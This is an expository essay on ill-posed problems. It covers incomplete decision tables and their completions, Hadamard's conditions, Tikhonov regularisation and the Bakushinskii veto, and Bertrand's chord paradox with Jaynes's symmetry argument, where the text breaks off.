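# Ill-posed problems: can there be a formal theory of what to do when the problem is not well specified?

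## What a problem has to specify, and the ways it can fail

The specification of a problem is everything needed to give it a definite set of correct answers. For a sum, that means the numbers and the operation. A choice requires the agent's options, the possible states of the world, the outcome of each option in each state, the probability of each state, and a standard for ranking the outcomes. Decision theory, the formal study of how agents should choose, starts once all of this is specified. In many problems that people face, parts of the specification are missing, ambiguous, contradictory or still developing.

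Such problems are ill-posed. The term comes from mathematics, where Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique and changes only slightly when the data change slightly. More broadly, "ill-posed" describes any problem with a defective specification. Mathematicians, decision theorists, philosophers of action and researchers in problem solving have all studied such defects. A common question in their work is whether any act can be optimal when nobody has supplied the standard or the options, since an optimal act, in the usual technical sense, is the best of the given options by a given standard.

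### The decision table

The philosopher Richard Bradley works through an example in *Decision Problems*, the first chapter of a book on decision theory for agents with limited knowledge and time. A traveller can walk to an appointment and arrive a little late, or take the bus and arrive early in light traffic but very late in heavy traffic. In the table below, each row is an act, each column is a state of the world, and each cell gives an outcome and its utility, a number for how good that outcome is for her.

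| | Heavy traffic (probability 0.5) | Light traffic (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | Arrives very late, pays for a ticket: 0 | Arrives early, pays for a ticket: 3 |
| Walk | Arrives a little late, no ticket: 1 | Arrives a little late, no ticket: 1 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an act *a* and states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

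EU(*a*) = P(*s*₁) × U(*a*, *s*₁) + … + P(*s*ₙ) × U(*a*, *s*ₙ)

The bus has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and walking has 1. The standard decision rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility, so the traveller should take the bus. If *p* is the probability of heavy traffic, the bus has an expected utility of 3 × (1 − *p*), which exceeds 1 as long as *p* is below two-thirds. Near two-thirds, a tiny change in *p* can change which act is better, but a wrong choice there loses little because the two expected utilities are almost equal.

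This layout goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in the 1950s treated an act as a function from states to outcomes. It requires that the states be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, that each state determine the outcome of each act, and that the choice of act not change the probabilities of the states.

A specification does not have to fix every number, however. Bradley's earlier essay *Decision Theory* (2014) uses the same example with utilities of −2 and 1 for the bus and −1 for walking. Adding 2 to each gives 0, 3 and 1, the figures in the table above, so the comparison between the bus and walking is the same at every value of *p*. It depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, not on where the scale has its zero.

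### Taking the table apart

The first way the problem can fail is that its list of acts is incomplete. There may be a taxi rank round the corner, or the traveller could telephone and move the appointment. The two expected utilities don't change, and the bus is still better than walking. But "best" now means only "better than the one alternative listed", so the table doesn't show whether the traveller should take the bus.

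A missing state does more damage, because it can change even the ranking of the listed acts. Suppose there is a third state, with a probability of 0.02, in which the bus trip has a utility of −100 (an accident, say) and walking still has 1. If the remaining probability is split evenly, the bus now has an expected utility of 0.49 × 0 + 0.49 × 3 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.53, and walking is the better choice. The traveller cannot limit the size of the error unless she can limit how bad the unlisted state might be.

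An outcome can also be unclear even when the states are well specified. In Bradley's example, heavy traffic may make the traveller so late that she loses the appointment. If *x* is the utility of taking the bus in heavy traffic, the bus has an expected utility of 1.5 + 0.5*x*, which beats walking only if *x* is above −1. Suppose arriving very late has a utility of 0 and losing the appointment has a utility of −4. Then the bus is better if heavy traffic would only make her very late, but walking is better if it would make her lose the appointment.

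Without utilities, the traveller may still rank early above a little late and a little late above very late, but this ranking is not enough to choose between the bus and walking. If very late is worth 0, a little late is worth 1, and light and heavy traffic are equally likely, the bus is better when arriving early is worth more than 2 and worse when it is worth less. The ranking is the same in both cases. Without probabilities, the traveller can only compare the acts state by state. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Neither act does so here, because the bus is better in light traffic and walking is better in heavy traffic. If one had dominated, the missing probabilities would not have mattered.

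The decision rule is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose we keep every number the same but replace expected utility with maximin, which picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The traveller should then walk, because the worst outcome of walking is 1 and the worst outcome of taking the bus is 0. Even a full table of acts, states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities doesn't determine an answer without a decision rule.

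Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, draw up a similar inventory from the agent's side. They count six things about which someone facing a choice may be unsure:

1. the range of possible states and outcomes;
2. the acts open to her;
3. which of the states actually holds;
4. the outcome of each act in each state;
5. how good each outcome is;
6. the rule for choosing among the acts.

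Savage's theory, as economists usually read it, reduces all of this to uncertainty about which state is actual. Bradley and Drechsler's main thesis is that such a reduction, which converts one kind of uncertainty into another, always makes the uncertainty more severe. Severity runs from certainty, through having enough information for a precise judgement and then only enough for an imprecise one, to having no information at all.

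The bus example illustrates this. Splitting the heavy-traffic column into "heavy, appointment kept" and "heavy, appointment lost" removes the doubt about what heavy traffic leads to, so every cell now holds a definite outcome. But the traveller, who had some idea how often the road is busy, now needs a probability for how long a stranger will wait for her, and she may have nothing to base it on. Bradley and Drechsler offer the thesis as a rough generalisation over the kinds of uncertainty they examine, not as a theorem, but it gives reason to doubt that careful enough redescription can repair every defective table.

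Bradley calls expected utility theory "not false but inapplicable" when an agent cannot set out the table or cannot reach the judgements that fill it, which he thinks happens quite often.

### Completions

Some gaps matter much more than others, so it helps to sort them. A *completion* of an incomplete problem is any fully specified problem that agrees with everything in the incomplete statement. If the statement leaves out only the probability of heavy traffic, each number from 0 to 1 gives a completion. If it also leaves out the decision rule, each combination of a number and a candidate rule gives one. There are then four possibilities.

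**The same act is best in every completion.** Suppose the traveller knows only that heavy traffic is no more probable than light. The bus is then worth at least 1.5 whatever the exact probability, so she can board without finding it out. Every actual decision table has harmless gaps like this. In Bradley's example, whether to take an umbrella depends on the probability of rain but not on the probability of a dust storm on Mars, so the table can omit Martian weather.

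**Different acts are best in different completions.** If the traveller can say only that the probability of heavy traffic is between 0.4 and 0.8, the bus has an expected utility between 0.6 and 1.8, and walking has a utility of 1. The problem is *underdetermined*, but she may still be able to rule out some acts. If she could also cycle, arriving a little later than on foot, with a utility of 0.8 in any traffic, the completions would still disagree about which act is best. But she could rule out cycling, because it is best in none of them.

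**There is no completion.** A friend tells the traveller that heavy traffic has a probability of 0.6 and light traffic 0.6, and that exactly one of them will occur. No assignment of probabilities fits, so the problem is *incoherent*. The same happens if the traveller insists on a utility for each way of travelling but also prefers the bus to walking, walking to cycling and cycling to the bus, because no three numbers can each be larger than the next in a circle. If a problem has no completions, it is trivially true that the bus is best in all of them, and equally true that walking is. Testing whether the completions agree is therefore informative only if at least one exists, which has to be checked first.

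**Nobody can describe the set of completions.** This happens when the traveller suspects that her list of states or acts is too short but cannot say what is missing. She then cannot describe the set over which agreement would have to hold. Having infinitely many completions does not by itself cause this failure, because a short phrase can describe an infinite set, such as the probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8.

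This classification sorts defects but leaves open what to do about them. Philosophers of vagueness use a similar notion, the *precisification*, which is an admissible way of making a vague word such as "tall" exact. On one well-known view, a sentence is true if it comes out true on every precisification. The similarity ends when someone has to act, because a borderline sentence can perhaps stay neither true nor false, but the traveller will eventually either be on the bus or not.

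### Hard, uncertain and disputed problems

Uncertainty alone does not make a problem ill-posed. The traveller with even odds on the traffic does not know when she will arrive, and she may take the bus and regret it. Her problem still has exactly one correct answer, because the table includes the probabilities she assigns to the traffic.

How difficult a problem is also differs from how well it is specified. The rules of chess settle which moves are legal and which final positions win, so in any position some move leads to the best result that a player can force. Nobody can work out that move for most positions because the search is too large. Chess is therefore a harder problem than the bus, but a much better specified one.

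Dispute is the most awkward of the three, because one line of research treats it as the defining feature of an ill-defined problem. *Defining the Ill-Defined*, by Nye, Boyce and Sottilare, is written for designers of tutoring software. It divides a task into states, actions, transitions between states, and goals, and counts any of these components as ill-defined when experts do not converge on a definite set of elements. The paper contrasts basic algebra with keeping a country stable, and notes that the United States and the Taliban wanted very different things from a stable government in Afghanistan.

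On another reading of that example, each side could in principle write down a complete table with its own utilities, and each table would have a best act. The question "what should be done about Afghanistan?" lacks a specification because it is asked on behalf of nobody in particular. So disagreement is evidence that a shared problem may have no agreed objective, but it does not show that either party's own problem is ill-posed. Nye and colleagues come close to this point when they list the causes of disagreement. Two programmers may disagree about whether code should be brief or thoroughly documented, but they might agree once they are told what the code is for. The simplest remedy Nye and colleagues offer also completes the problem, by having the designer pick one point of view and keep to it. They acknowledge that the resulting performance measures are "objective" only because the designer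 has held the subject constant.

### Wording, world or solver

Sometimes the defect is in how the question is put. An example is the Monty Hall problem, which Marilyn vos Savant made famous in her magazine column. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks a door, then the host opens another to show a goat and offers a swap. Whether the contestant should switch depends on the rule the host was following. If he had to open a door with a goat and offer the swap, switching wins two times in three. If he opened one of the other doors at random and it happened to hide a goat, switching wins half the time. If he offers the swap only to contestants who have picked the car, switching always loses. *Likelihood-based solution to the Monty Hall puzzle and a related 3-prisoner paradox* (2020) notes that the same open door can mean different things under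 different set-ups.

The mathematician Richard Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, points out that the problem is to choose an action, not to find a probability, and argues that other authors have misidentified the essential problem. He also treats the show as a game between two players, in which switching is the minimax solution, the one with the best guaranteed result. A contestant who picks her first door at random will miss the car two times in three wherever the producers have put it, and switching turns every miss into a win, so she doesn't need a probability for the car's position. The solution still depends on the host having to open a goat door and offer the swap, and whether he had to must be checked in the wording of the problem.

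Stating a problem more carefully does not always make it well specified. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, notes that if the world is not deterministic, no description of the conditions under which someone tosses a coin will determine how it lands, so tossing it has no definite outcome to enter in the decision table. (One can enter a probability distribution over outcomes, but that changes what an outcome is.) He raises a similar doubt about values. Someone torn between helping a friend and furthering her own interests may have no settled preference to discover, in which case a more careful statement of the problem could not include one.

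In other cases, a problem is ill-defined because of the solver's limits. A problem that looks vague to a beginner can be routine for an expert. Nye and colleagues compare a teenager on a dance floor for the first time with a professional dancer in a Broadway show. Aleven, Ashley and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Intelligent Tutoring Systems for Ill-Defined Domains*, trace this question to Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, who asked in 1969 why a problem should be ill-defined for one solver and not for another. His colleague Herbert Simon called a problem "ill-structured" for a given solver if the solver has no definite test for answers, has no fixed space of options or doesn't know what effects actions will have.

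The same research group later proposed a definition that covers nearly all of this. *Concepts, Structures, and Goals* (Lynch, Ashley and colleagues, 2009) calls a problem ill-defined when essential concepts, relations or criteria are unspecified or underspecified, open-textured, or intractable, so that the solver has to "recharacterize" them. An open-textured concept, such as "vehicle" in a statute, has no absolute definition. Aleven and colleagues had found that computer models deal with such concepts by imposing a definition, asking the user for one, reasoning from past cases, or ignoring the difficulty. Imposing a definition and asking for one are ways of choosing a completion.

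The definition by Lynch and colleagues is broader than one based on completions, mainly because it includes intractable problems. This makes sense for teaching, because a student who cannot search a problem exhaustively has to restate it in a form she can handle, just as she would if the problem were vague. But grouping intractable problems with underspecified ones obscures whether an optimal act exists. A difficult chess position has a best move even if nobody can find it, while an underdetermined brief may have no best answer, however much computing power the solver has.

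### Three answers

On the strictest view, no act is optimal when the problem's specification is defective. An act can be optimal only relative to a set of options and a standard, just as a person can be taller only relative to someone else. If the options or the standard are missing, the word "optimal" doesn't apply. People who hold this view can still call an act sensible, lucky or kind, but not the best solution to an incompletely stated problem.

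A more permissive view is that an act can be optimal once somebody has completed the problem, or under a rule that considers all the completions together. Bradley calls the first route making up one's mind and the second adopting a different decision rule, and they can lead to different acts. The traveller, for example, puts the probability of heavy traffic between 0.4 and 0.8. If she settles on 0.6, the bus has an expected utility of 1.2 and she should take it. A common rule for sets of probabilities is to choose the act whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. The lowest figure for the bus is 0.6, so by that rule she should walk. Bradley and Drechsler think this rule is arguably too cautious and mention others, including a weighted sum of the highest and lowest values. With equal weights, the bus scores 1.2 again. Anyone who takes the permissive view therefore has to say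 where the completion or the rule comes from, since the original problem contains neither.

The remaining answer is to assess the procedure rather than the act. Even if nobody can say whether the traveller chose the best act, we can still judge whether she checked the traffic report, thought of the taxi and stopped deliberating before the bus left. Some teachers of subjects without agreed answers already work like this. Nye and colleagues describe a game called PolicyWorld, which breaks thinking about public policy into steps of structured inquiry and trains students in those steps, largely without addressing which policies are good. But judging a procedure also requires a standard, and on this view somebody must be able to state that standard while the problem is still unfinished.

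## How mathematics handles unstable and underdetermined problems

On one of the views just described, a person can complete a defective problem and then solve it. Mathematicians have the most developed theory of how to do this. They have methods for problems that have no solution, more than one solution or an unstable solution, and have proved what extra information those methods need.

### Hadamard's conditions

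Hadamard began to set out his conditions in 1902, while studying the partial differential equations of physics. Clason (2020), in *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, states them for an equation *Tx* = *y*, where *T* is a linear operation that turns an unknown *x* into data *y*. A solution *x* must exist for every *y*, it must be unique, and it must depend continuously on *y*, meaning that the error in *x* shrinks to zero as the error in *y* does.

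Hadamard thought that problems failing these conditions had no physical meaning. His best-known example uses Laplace's equation, which describes steady temperatures in a metal plate. Suppose someone measures the temperature along one edge, and how fast it changes with distance from that edge, and wants to calculate the temperature further in. Let the measured rate of change contain an error of sin(100*x*)/100, where *x* is the position along the edge. This error is never larger than 0.01, but it makes the calculated temperature wrong by up to 1.1 at a distance of 0.1 from the edge, and by up to 24,000 at 0.2. Since physical measurements always contain some error, Hadamard argued that a phenomenon that depended this sensitively on its data would appear to happen by chance, even if it followed a law.

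Inverse problems changed this view. Solving an inverse problem means finding a cause from measurements of its effect. A CT scanner, for example, records how much X-ray beams weaken as they cross a body, and a computer reconstructs the tissue inside from those measurements. Clason also mentions testing materials without damaging them and calibrating financial models. In many such problems, the process that turns the cause into the effect smooths out fine detail, so reversing it amplifies measurement errors along with the detail. The reconstruction is therefore unstable, even though the patient's tissue has a definite arrangement.

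Even finding the slope of a curve is an ill-posed problem. In Clason's example, the measured curve contains an error *δ* sin(*kt*/*δ*), which is never larger than *δ* but makes the slope wrong by as much as *k*. With *δ* = 0.001 and *k* = 5, the curve is off by at most 0.001 and its slope by up to 5. Clason adds that the problem becomes well-posed if we count two curves as close only when their slopes are also close. But to get data that accurate, we would have to measure the slope, which is what we wanted to find. Whether a problem is well-posed therefore depends on how we measure closeness, which is part of the problem's specification.

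Failures of the first two conditions are easier to repair. Suppose two readings of the same total give *x* + *y* = 2 and *x* + *y* = 2.1. The equations contradict each other, so the problem is incoherent. The method of least squares instead finds values that minimize the sum of the squared misfits, here any pair with *x* + *y* = 2.05. Infinitely many pairs qualify, so a second convention picks the smallest, meaning the pair closest to (0, 0), which is (1.025, 1.025). These conventions give an answer by changing the question, first to which pairs fit best and then to which of those is smallest.

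### A worked example

Take the two equations

*x* + *y* = 2
*x* + 1.001*y* = 2.001

The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2.001 have the solution (1, 1). If the last number is 2.002 instead, the solution is (0, 2). The equations describe two almost parallel lines, so a slight shift in one of them moves the crossing point a long way.

This problem technically satisfies Hadamard's third condition, because the solution never moves by more than about 2,000 times the change in the data. Mathematicians call such a system *ill-conditioned*. In an ill-posed problem, such as finding a slope, the magnification has no upper limit, which can happen only when the unknown has infinitely many degrees of freedom, as a function does. But the small system shows the same practical difficulty, and we can work through it by hand.

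The standard remedy, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, is an example of regularisation, which means making a problem well-posed by adding an assumption about what the solution is like. Tikhonov regularisation minimises the misfit plus a weight times the squared size of the solution. If *d* is the last number in the data and *α* is the weight, we minimise

(*x* + *y* − 2)² + (*x* + 1.001*y* − *d*)² + *α*(*x*² + *y*²)

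Setting the derivatives to zero gives two new equations. For *α* = 0.01 and *d* = 2.001, they are

2.01*x* + 2.001*y* = 4.001
2.001*x* + 2.012001*y* = 4.003001

and their solution is about (0.997, 0.998). For *d* = 2.002, the right-hand sides become 4.002 and 4.004002, and the solution is again about (0.997, 0.998). The penalty works by changing the determinant, the number by which we divide when solving the equations. Without the penalty the determinant is 0.000001, and with it about 0.04.

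The stability has a cost. If the truth was (0, 2) and *d* = 2.002 was an exact measurement, the unregularised equations would have found the truth and Tikhonov's method misses it by about 1.41. The method prefers (1, 1) only because that point is closer to (0, 0). Someone who expects the solution to be near (0, 2) could penalise the squared distance from there instead, with the same weight:

| Method | *d* = 2.001 | *d* = 2.002 |
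|---|---|---|
| Solve the equations exactly | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Penalise distance from (0, 0) | (0.997, 0.998) | (0.997, 0.998) |
| Penalise distance from (0, 2) | (0.000, 2.000) | (0.000, 2.000) |

Both penalties make the problem stable, and both solutions fit the data to within a hundredth. The data determine the sum of *x* and *y* quite accurately, but how that sum is split between *x* and *y* depends almost entirely on the penalty.

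### The penalty as a prior

A Bayesian would describe the penalty as a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown before anyone looks at the data. Suppose each measurement has a normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*, and *x* and *y* have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation *t*. The probability of a pair (*x*, *y*) given the data is then proportional to

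exp(−misfit / 2*s*²) × exp(−(*x*² + *y*²) / 2*t*²)

The most probable pair is the one that minimises the misfit plus (*s*²/*t*²)(*x*² + *y*²). This is Tikhonov's formula with *α* = *s*²/*t*².

This reading gives a way to judge whether a weight is reasonable. With *α* = 0.01, the prior's standard deviation is ten times that of the measurement errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.001, the prior's is 0.01, which makes even (1, 1) practically impossible. A more believable prior, with a standard deviation of 1, gives *α* = 0.000001. For *d* = 2.002, the most probable pair is then about (0.80, 1.20).

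The Bayesian answer also measures the remaining uncertainty. In the direction in which *x* rises as *y* falls, the standard deviation was 1 before the measurements and is about 0.89 after them, so the measurements provide very little information about the split between *x* and *y*. But the method does not supply the prior, and attempts to derive it from symmetry alone run into difficulty with Bertrand's chord problem.

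*Beyond the Bakushinskii veto* (Harrach, Jahn and Potthast, 2018) contrasts this approach, in which the solution is random, with the frequentist one, in which the solution is fixed and only the measurements are random. Most convergence theorems belong to a still older setting in which nothing is random and the error has a known maximum size.

### Choosing the weight

That maximum size is the noise level, *δ*. The error of a regularised solution is at most the sum of two parts. One is the measurement error as magnified by the method, which grows as the weight gets smaller. The other is the distortion caused by the penalty, which shrinks with the weight but would be present even with perfect data. In the example, a weight of 0.01 cuts the greatest possible magnification from about 2,000 to about 0.5, but causes a distortion of 1.41 if the true solution is (0, 2).

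The *discrepancy principle*, due to Vladimir Morozov, uses the noise level *δ* to balance the two. Even the true solution can misfit the data by as much as *δ*, so there is no reason to require a closer fit, which might only reproduce the noise. The principle chooses the largest weight for which the misfit, measured as a distance, is at most *τδ*, where *τ* is a fixed number slightly above 1.

Let *d* = 2.002 and *τ* = 1.1. If the noise level is 0.001, the principle selects a weight of about 0.0012 and the solution is (0.999, 1.000). If the noise level is 0.0001, the same data give a weight of about 0.00000005 and the solution is (0.16, 1.84).

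Mathematicians call a method *convergent* if its largest possible error, over all data within *δ* of the exact data, goes to zero as *δ* does. This must hold for all exact data for which the problem has a least-squares solution. Clason proves that every regularisation has a convergent rule that sets the weight from the noise level alone. The weight must go to zero, but slowly enough that *δ* times the magnification factor also goes to zero. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that the discrepancy principle, which also uses the data, typically gives convergent methods too.

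This guarantee applies only in the limit as the noise disappears, so it doesn't bound the error at any given noise level. It also doesn't establish how quickly the error shrinks. For a truly ill-posed problem, a guaranteed rate requires a further assumption about the solution, usually that it is smooth in some specified sense.

When an underdetermined problem has several solutions that fit the exact data, Tikhonov's method converges to the smallest of them, which may not be the true one. Suppose the only equation is *x* + *y* = 2 and the true solution is (0, 2). As the measurement improves and the weight shrinks, the method converges to (1, 1). Better data eventually overcome instability, but they cannot be used to distinguish solutions that predict exactly the same data.

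### Bakushinskii's result

People often don't know the noise level, so a rule that chooses the weight from the noisy data alone would be useful. In the mid-1980s, Anatoly Bakushinskii proved that no such rule can give a convergent method for a truly ill-posed problem. Mathematicians call this result the Bakushinskii veto.

The theorem, as Clason presents it, concerns a bounded linear operation *T* between Hilbert spaces (spaces, often of functions, with well-behaved notions of length and angle). If the rule that takes exact data to the smallest least-squares solution is discontinuous, no regularisation whose weight is chosen from the noisy data alone is convergent in the worst-case sense above. Becker's version of the theorem, in *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto* (2010), is that a convergent method using only the data exists if and only if the exact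 solution depends continuously on the data.

Suppose such a method exists, and give it data *z* that have an exact solution. Since the method doesn't use the noise level *δ*, it returns the same answer for *z* however small *δ* is. Because *z* might be free of error, this answer must be the exact solution for *z*, or the method wouldn't converge. But *z* might also be a noisy measurement of some nearby *y*, so the method's answers must approach the exact solution for *y* as *z* approaches *y*. Since these answers are themselves exact solutions, the exact solution would have to depend continuously on the data, which it doesn't in an ill-posed problem of this kind.

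Finding a curve's slope from a record of the curve is an unstable problem. If the record has a tiny ripple, it may be an exact record of a rippled curve or a slightly inaccurate record of a smooth one, and these two curves have very different slopes.

A rigorous theory of ill-posed problems exists, but its guarantees depend on information from outside the data. This information can be the noise level, but Becker notes that a method due to Ivanov instead uses an upper bound on the size of the solution to ensure convergence. In the small example, knowing that the solution is within 1.5 of (0, 0) would rule out (0, 2) but not (1, 1).

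### Exceptions and random noise

Rules that use only the data often work well in practice, and Clason gives two reasons why this doesn't contradict the theorem. First, the theorem doesn't cover problems with finitely many unknowns, though any successful rule for them must depend on the number of unknowns. Second, the proof uses noisy data that could be exact data for some other solution. When *T* smooths its input, real measurement errors are usually too rough for the noisy data to be exact data for any solution. If we assume that the noisy data never have an exact solution, even in the least-squares sense, a class of popular rules gives convergent methods.

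One of these rules, the *quasi-optimality principle*, tries a decreasing list of weights and picks the one where moving to the next weight changes the solution least. Choosing where the list ends is in effect an assumption about how much noise to expect, and it can go unnoticed. In the small example, with *d* = 2.002 and weights falling by a factor of ten from 1 to 10⁻⁶, the rule gives a solution close to (1, 1). If the list continues to 10⁻¹¹, it gives one close to (0, 2).

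Harrach and colleagues study the case where the measurement can be repeated. They average the results, estimate the noise level from how much the measurements vary, and apply the discrepancy principle as if that estimate were correct. For the kinds of operation they study, the probability that the error in the solution exceeds any fixed size goes to zero as the number of measurements grows. The method doesn't require knowing the distribution of the noise, but the measurements must be independent, come from the same distribution with finite variance, and be correct on average, since repeating the measurement will not reveal that an instrument always reads slightly high.

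The average squared error, however, may not go to zero. Harrach and colleagues construct a case in which, with a very small probability, the noise is much larger than its estimate. The discrepancy principle then selects a weight that is far too small, and the resulting errors are so large that they dominate the average. Someone concerned about rare but very large errors might therefore reject the method, even though it is almost certain to come close to the truth.

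Becker studies random noise more generally and finds that the veto still applies if the noise may come from any distribution in a sufficiently broad class. If it comes from one known distribution, however, a convergent method that uses only the data can exist even for an ill-posed problem. Her example is Gaussian white noise. When the exact data form a sufficiently smooth curve, most of the jump between neighbouring readings is noise, so the jumps can be used to estimate the noise level. Becker concludes that researchers were wrong to assume that the veto always extends to random noise. Her method still relies on outside information about the type of noise and the smoothness of the exact data.

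### From inverse problems to decisions

Part of the proof of Bakushinskii's theorem has a simple counterpart for decision tables, although the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. If an incomplete problem has two completions and no act is best in both, then no rule that uses only the incomplete statement can pick a best act in each.

Sometimes a decision doesn't depend on the unstable part of the solution. In the small example, *x* + *y* is 2 for both data sets, so someone paying a bill for the total doesn't need a penalty term. But if two people are splitting the bill, they need to know *x* and *y* separately, and the penalty term will largely determine how much each pays.

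Instability can also matter less in a decision than in a measurement. The traveller's best act does not depend continuously on the probability of heavy traffic, because it switches at two-thirds, but near that point the wrong act is only slightly worse than the best one.

The convergence theorems are harder to carry over, because they measure error as the distance from a true solution that exists before any measurement. If people have settled preferences, inferring them from behaviour is an inverse problem of this kind. But someone torn between a friend's interests and her own, as in Bradley's example, may have no settled preference to infer. We could still regularise her problem by favouring equal weights for the two, which would give a stable recommendation, but there would be no true solution for it to approach, however much we learned about her. Someone might defend the equal weights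 as fair or cautious, but not as an accurate estimate of what she wants.

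## When the probabilities are not given: Bertrand's chord

A Bayesian can make an unstable problem stable by adding a prior, but needs some way to choose it. The oldest proposal is the *principle of indifference*. If we know of no reason to favour any of several alternatives, we should give them all the same probability. For example, each face of a six-sided die gets a probability of 1/6. Jacob Bernoulli called this the principle of insufficient reason, and John Maynard Keynes later gave it its present name.

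In 1888 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem in which the principle of indifference seems to give three different answers. If the principle always worked, missing probabilities would hardly be a defect in a decision table. A traveller who knew nothing about the traffic could give heavy and light traffic a probability of one-half each and take the bus.

### One chord, three answers

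A chord is a straight line joining two points on a circle. Bertrand supposed that someone draws a chord at random, and compared its length with the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. What is the probability that the chord is longer? (Bertrand actually asked for the probability that it is shorter, but later authors have turned the question round.)

Let the circle have a radius of 1. Each side of the triangle is then 1/2 from the centre. The closer a chord passes to the centre, the longer it is, so a chord is longer than the side of the triangle exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre. There are at least three ways to work out the probability that it does.

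**The radius method** uses all the chords perpendicular to a fixed diameter. Each chord's midpoint lies on that diameter, at a distance between 0 and 1 from the centre. If all distances are equally probable, the distance is below 1/2 with probability 1/2, so the answer is 1/2.

**The endpoint method.** We fix one end of the chord and turn the triangle so that one corner is at that end. The three corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than the triangle's side if its other end falls on the arc opposite the fixed end. If that other end is equally likely to be anywhere on the circumference, the probability is 1/3.

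The midpoint method chooses a chord by choosing its midpoint, which determines every chord except a diameter. The chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle if its midpoint falls inside a circle of radius 1/2 around the centre. That circle has a quarter of the area of the large one, so if all positions inside the large circle are equally probable, the answer is 1/4.

Each method also gives a probability that the chord passes within any distance *t* of the centre:

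| Method | What is equally probable | Probability of passing within *t* | Probability of a longer chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | Equal steps in distance from the centre | *t* | 1/2 |
| Endpoint | Equal arcs of the circumference | (2/π) arcsin *t* | 1/3 |
| Midpoint | Equal areas inside the circle | *t*² | 1/4 |

We can count the faces of a die, but with infinitely many possibilities we need another way to measure how large a set of them is. For a random number between 2 and 4, the obvious measure is length, so intervals of equal length get equal probabilities. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), argues that chords have no such natural measure. To measure a set of chords, we have to match each chord with something we can already measure, such as a distance, an arc or a point in the circle, and different matchings give different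 answers about which sets of chords are equally large.

Shackel thinks that the midpoint method's answer can be excluded. The method matches all the diameters with a single point, the centre, and so gives them a probability of zero, although together they cover the whole circle. This argument seems to exclude the other two answers as well, because their methods also give the diameters a probability of zero. In any case, *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) avoids the difficulty by excluding diameters from the problem, and all three answers remain.

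### Several questions or one

Bertrand concluded that his question was ill-posed. Shackel distinguishes two things this could mean. The question may be definite but lack a unique answer, like a pair of simultaneous equations with infinitely many solutions. Or it may be so vague or ambiguous that it doesn't pick out one problem. Only the first kind of ill-posed question would count against the principle of indifference, because nobody expects a principle to yield an answer before the question is specified.

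A defender of the principle therefore has two strategies. The *distinction strategy* is to argue that Bertrand conflated several questions, each of which has one answer. The *well-posing strategy* is to argue that he asked one question and that the principle, properly applied, gives it one answer.

Marinoff, in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox* (1994), adopts the distinction strategy. He points out that Bertrand never specified a procedure for generating the chord. The procedure might start on the circumference, outside the circle or inside it, and Marinoff reads Bertrand's three answers as answering a different question for each starting point. He distinguishes seven versions of the question and allows that there may be infinitely many. On this view, "at random" is incomplete, as "the weight of Fred" is when nobody has said which Fred.

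Shackel objects that a question with several routes to an answer is still one question. If someone asks the way to the bank, we may need to know whether they want the river or their money. But once we know they want the river, the question isn't ambiguous just because several paths lead there. Similarly, Shackel thinks that Bertrand's question was about random choice in general, and that we understand what Bertrand was asking. He also draws on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's objection that the principle was meant to turn an incompletely described problem into a definite one. If somebody must first tell us which quantity to treat as uniform, the principle adds little.

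The comparison with the river is doubtful, because different paths to a river all end at the river, whereas different ways of drawing a chord give different probabilities. Shackel's other argument is stronger. The principle is supposed to apply to ignorance, and not knowing which procedure someone used is a form of ignorance, so it seems the principle should apply to the procedures too.

If we give Bertrand's three methods equal probabilities, the chance of a longer chord is the average of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which is 13/36, or about 0.361. But two of the methods pick a midpoint and one picks an end. If we give these two kinds of method equal probabilities, and split the first kind's share equally between its two methods, we get 17/48, or about 0.354. We also had no reason to consider only three methods. Shackel calls this approach *meta-indifference* and argues that the paradox recurs, since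 the set of all possible probability assignments for chords has no natural measure either.

### Jaynes's argument from symmetry

The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried the well-posing strategy. He wanted to rescue the principle because physics had relied on it successfully. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, correctly predicted how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density by deciding which arrangements of molecules were equally possible, without any data on how often they occurred.

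Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, proposes that we be indifferent between problems instead of between events. Two people with the same information about their problems should assign the same probabilities. Bertrand didn't specify which way the observer faces, how large the circle is or where it lies. Jaynes reasons that if Bertrand's question has an answer, it can't depend on any of these things. He illustrates the argument with someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor.

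*Orientation.* Two observers facing different directions see the same problem, so they must treat all directions alike. That leaves only the straw's distance from the centre to consider. Let *G*(*t*) be the probability that a straw crossing a circle of radius 1 passes within *t* of its centre. The answer to Bertrand's question is *G*(1/2).

*Size.* Draw a smaller circle of radius *a* around the same centre. Of the straws that cross the smaller circle, a proportion *G*(*at*)/*G*(*a*) pass within *t* times its radius of the centre. If the size of the circle makes no difference, this proportion must equal *G*(*t*), so

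*G*(*at*) = *G*(*a*) × *G*(*t*)

The solutions are powers, *G*(*t*) = *t*^*q*, where *q* is any positive number. The radius method has *q* = 1 and the midpoint method has *q* = 2. The endpoint method is ruled out because its *G* is not a power. If straws fell on one circle as the endpoint method assumes, the chance of a longer chord would be 1/3 for that circle but about 0.48 for a circle with the same centre and half the radius.

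But orientation and size do not settle the question, because the probability of a longer chord is (1/2)^*q*, which can be any number strictly between 0 and 1.

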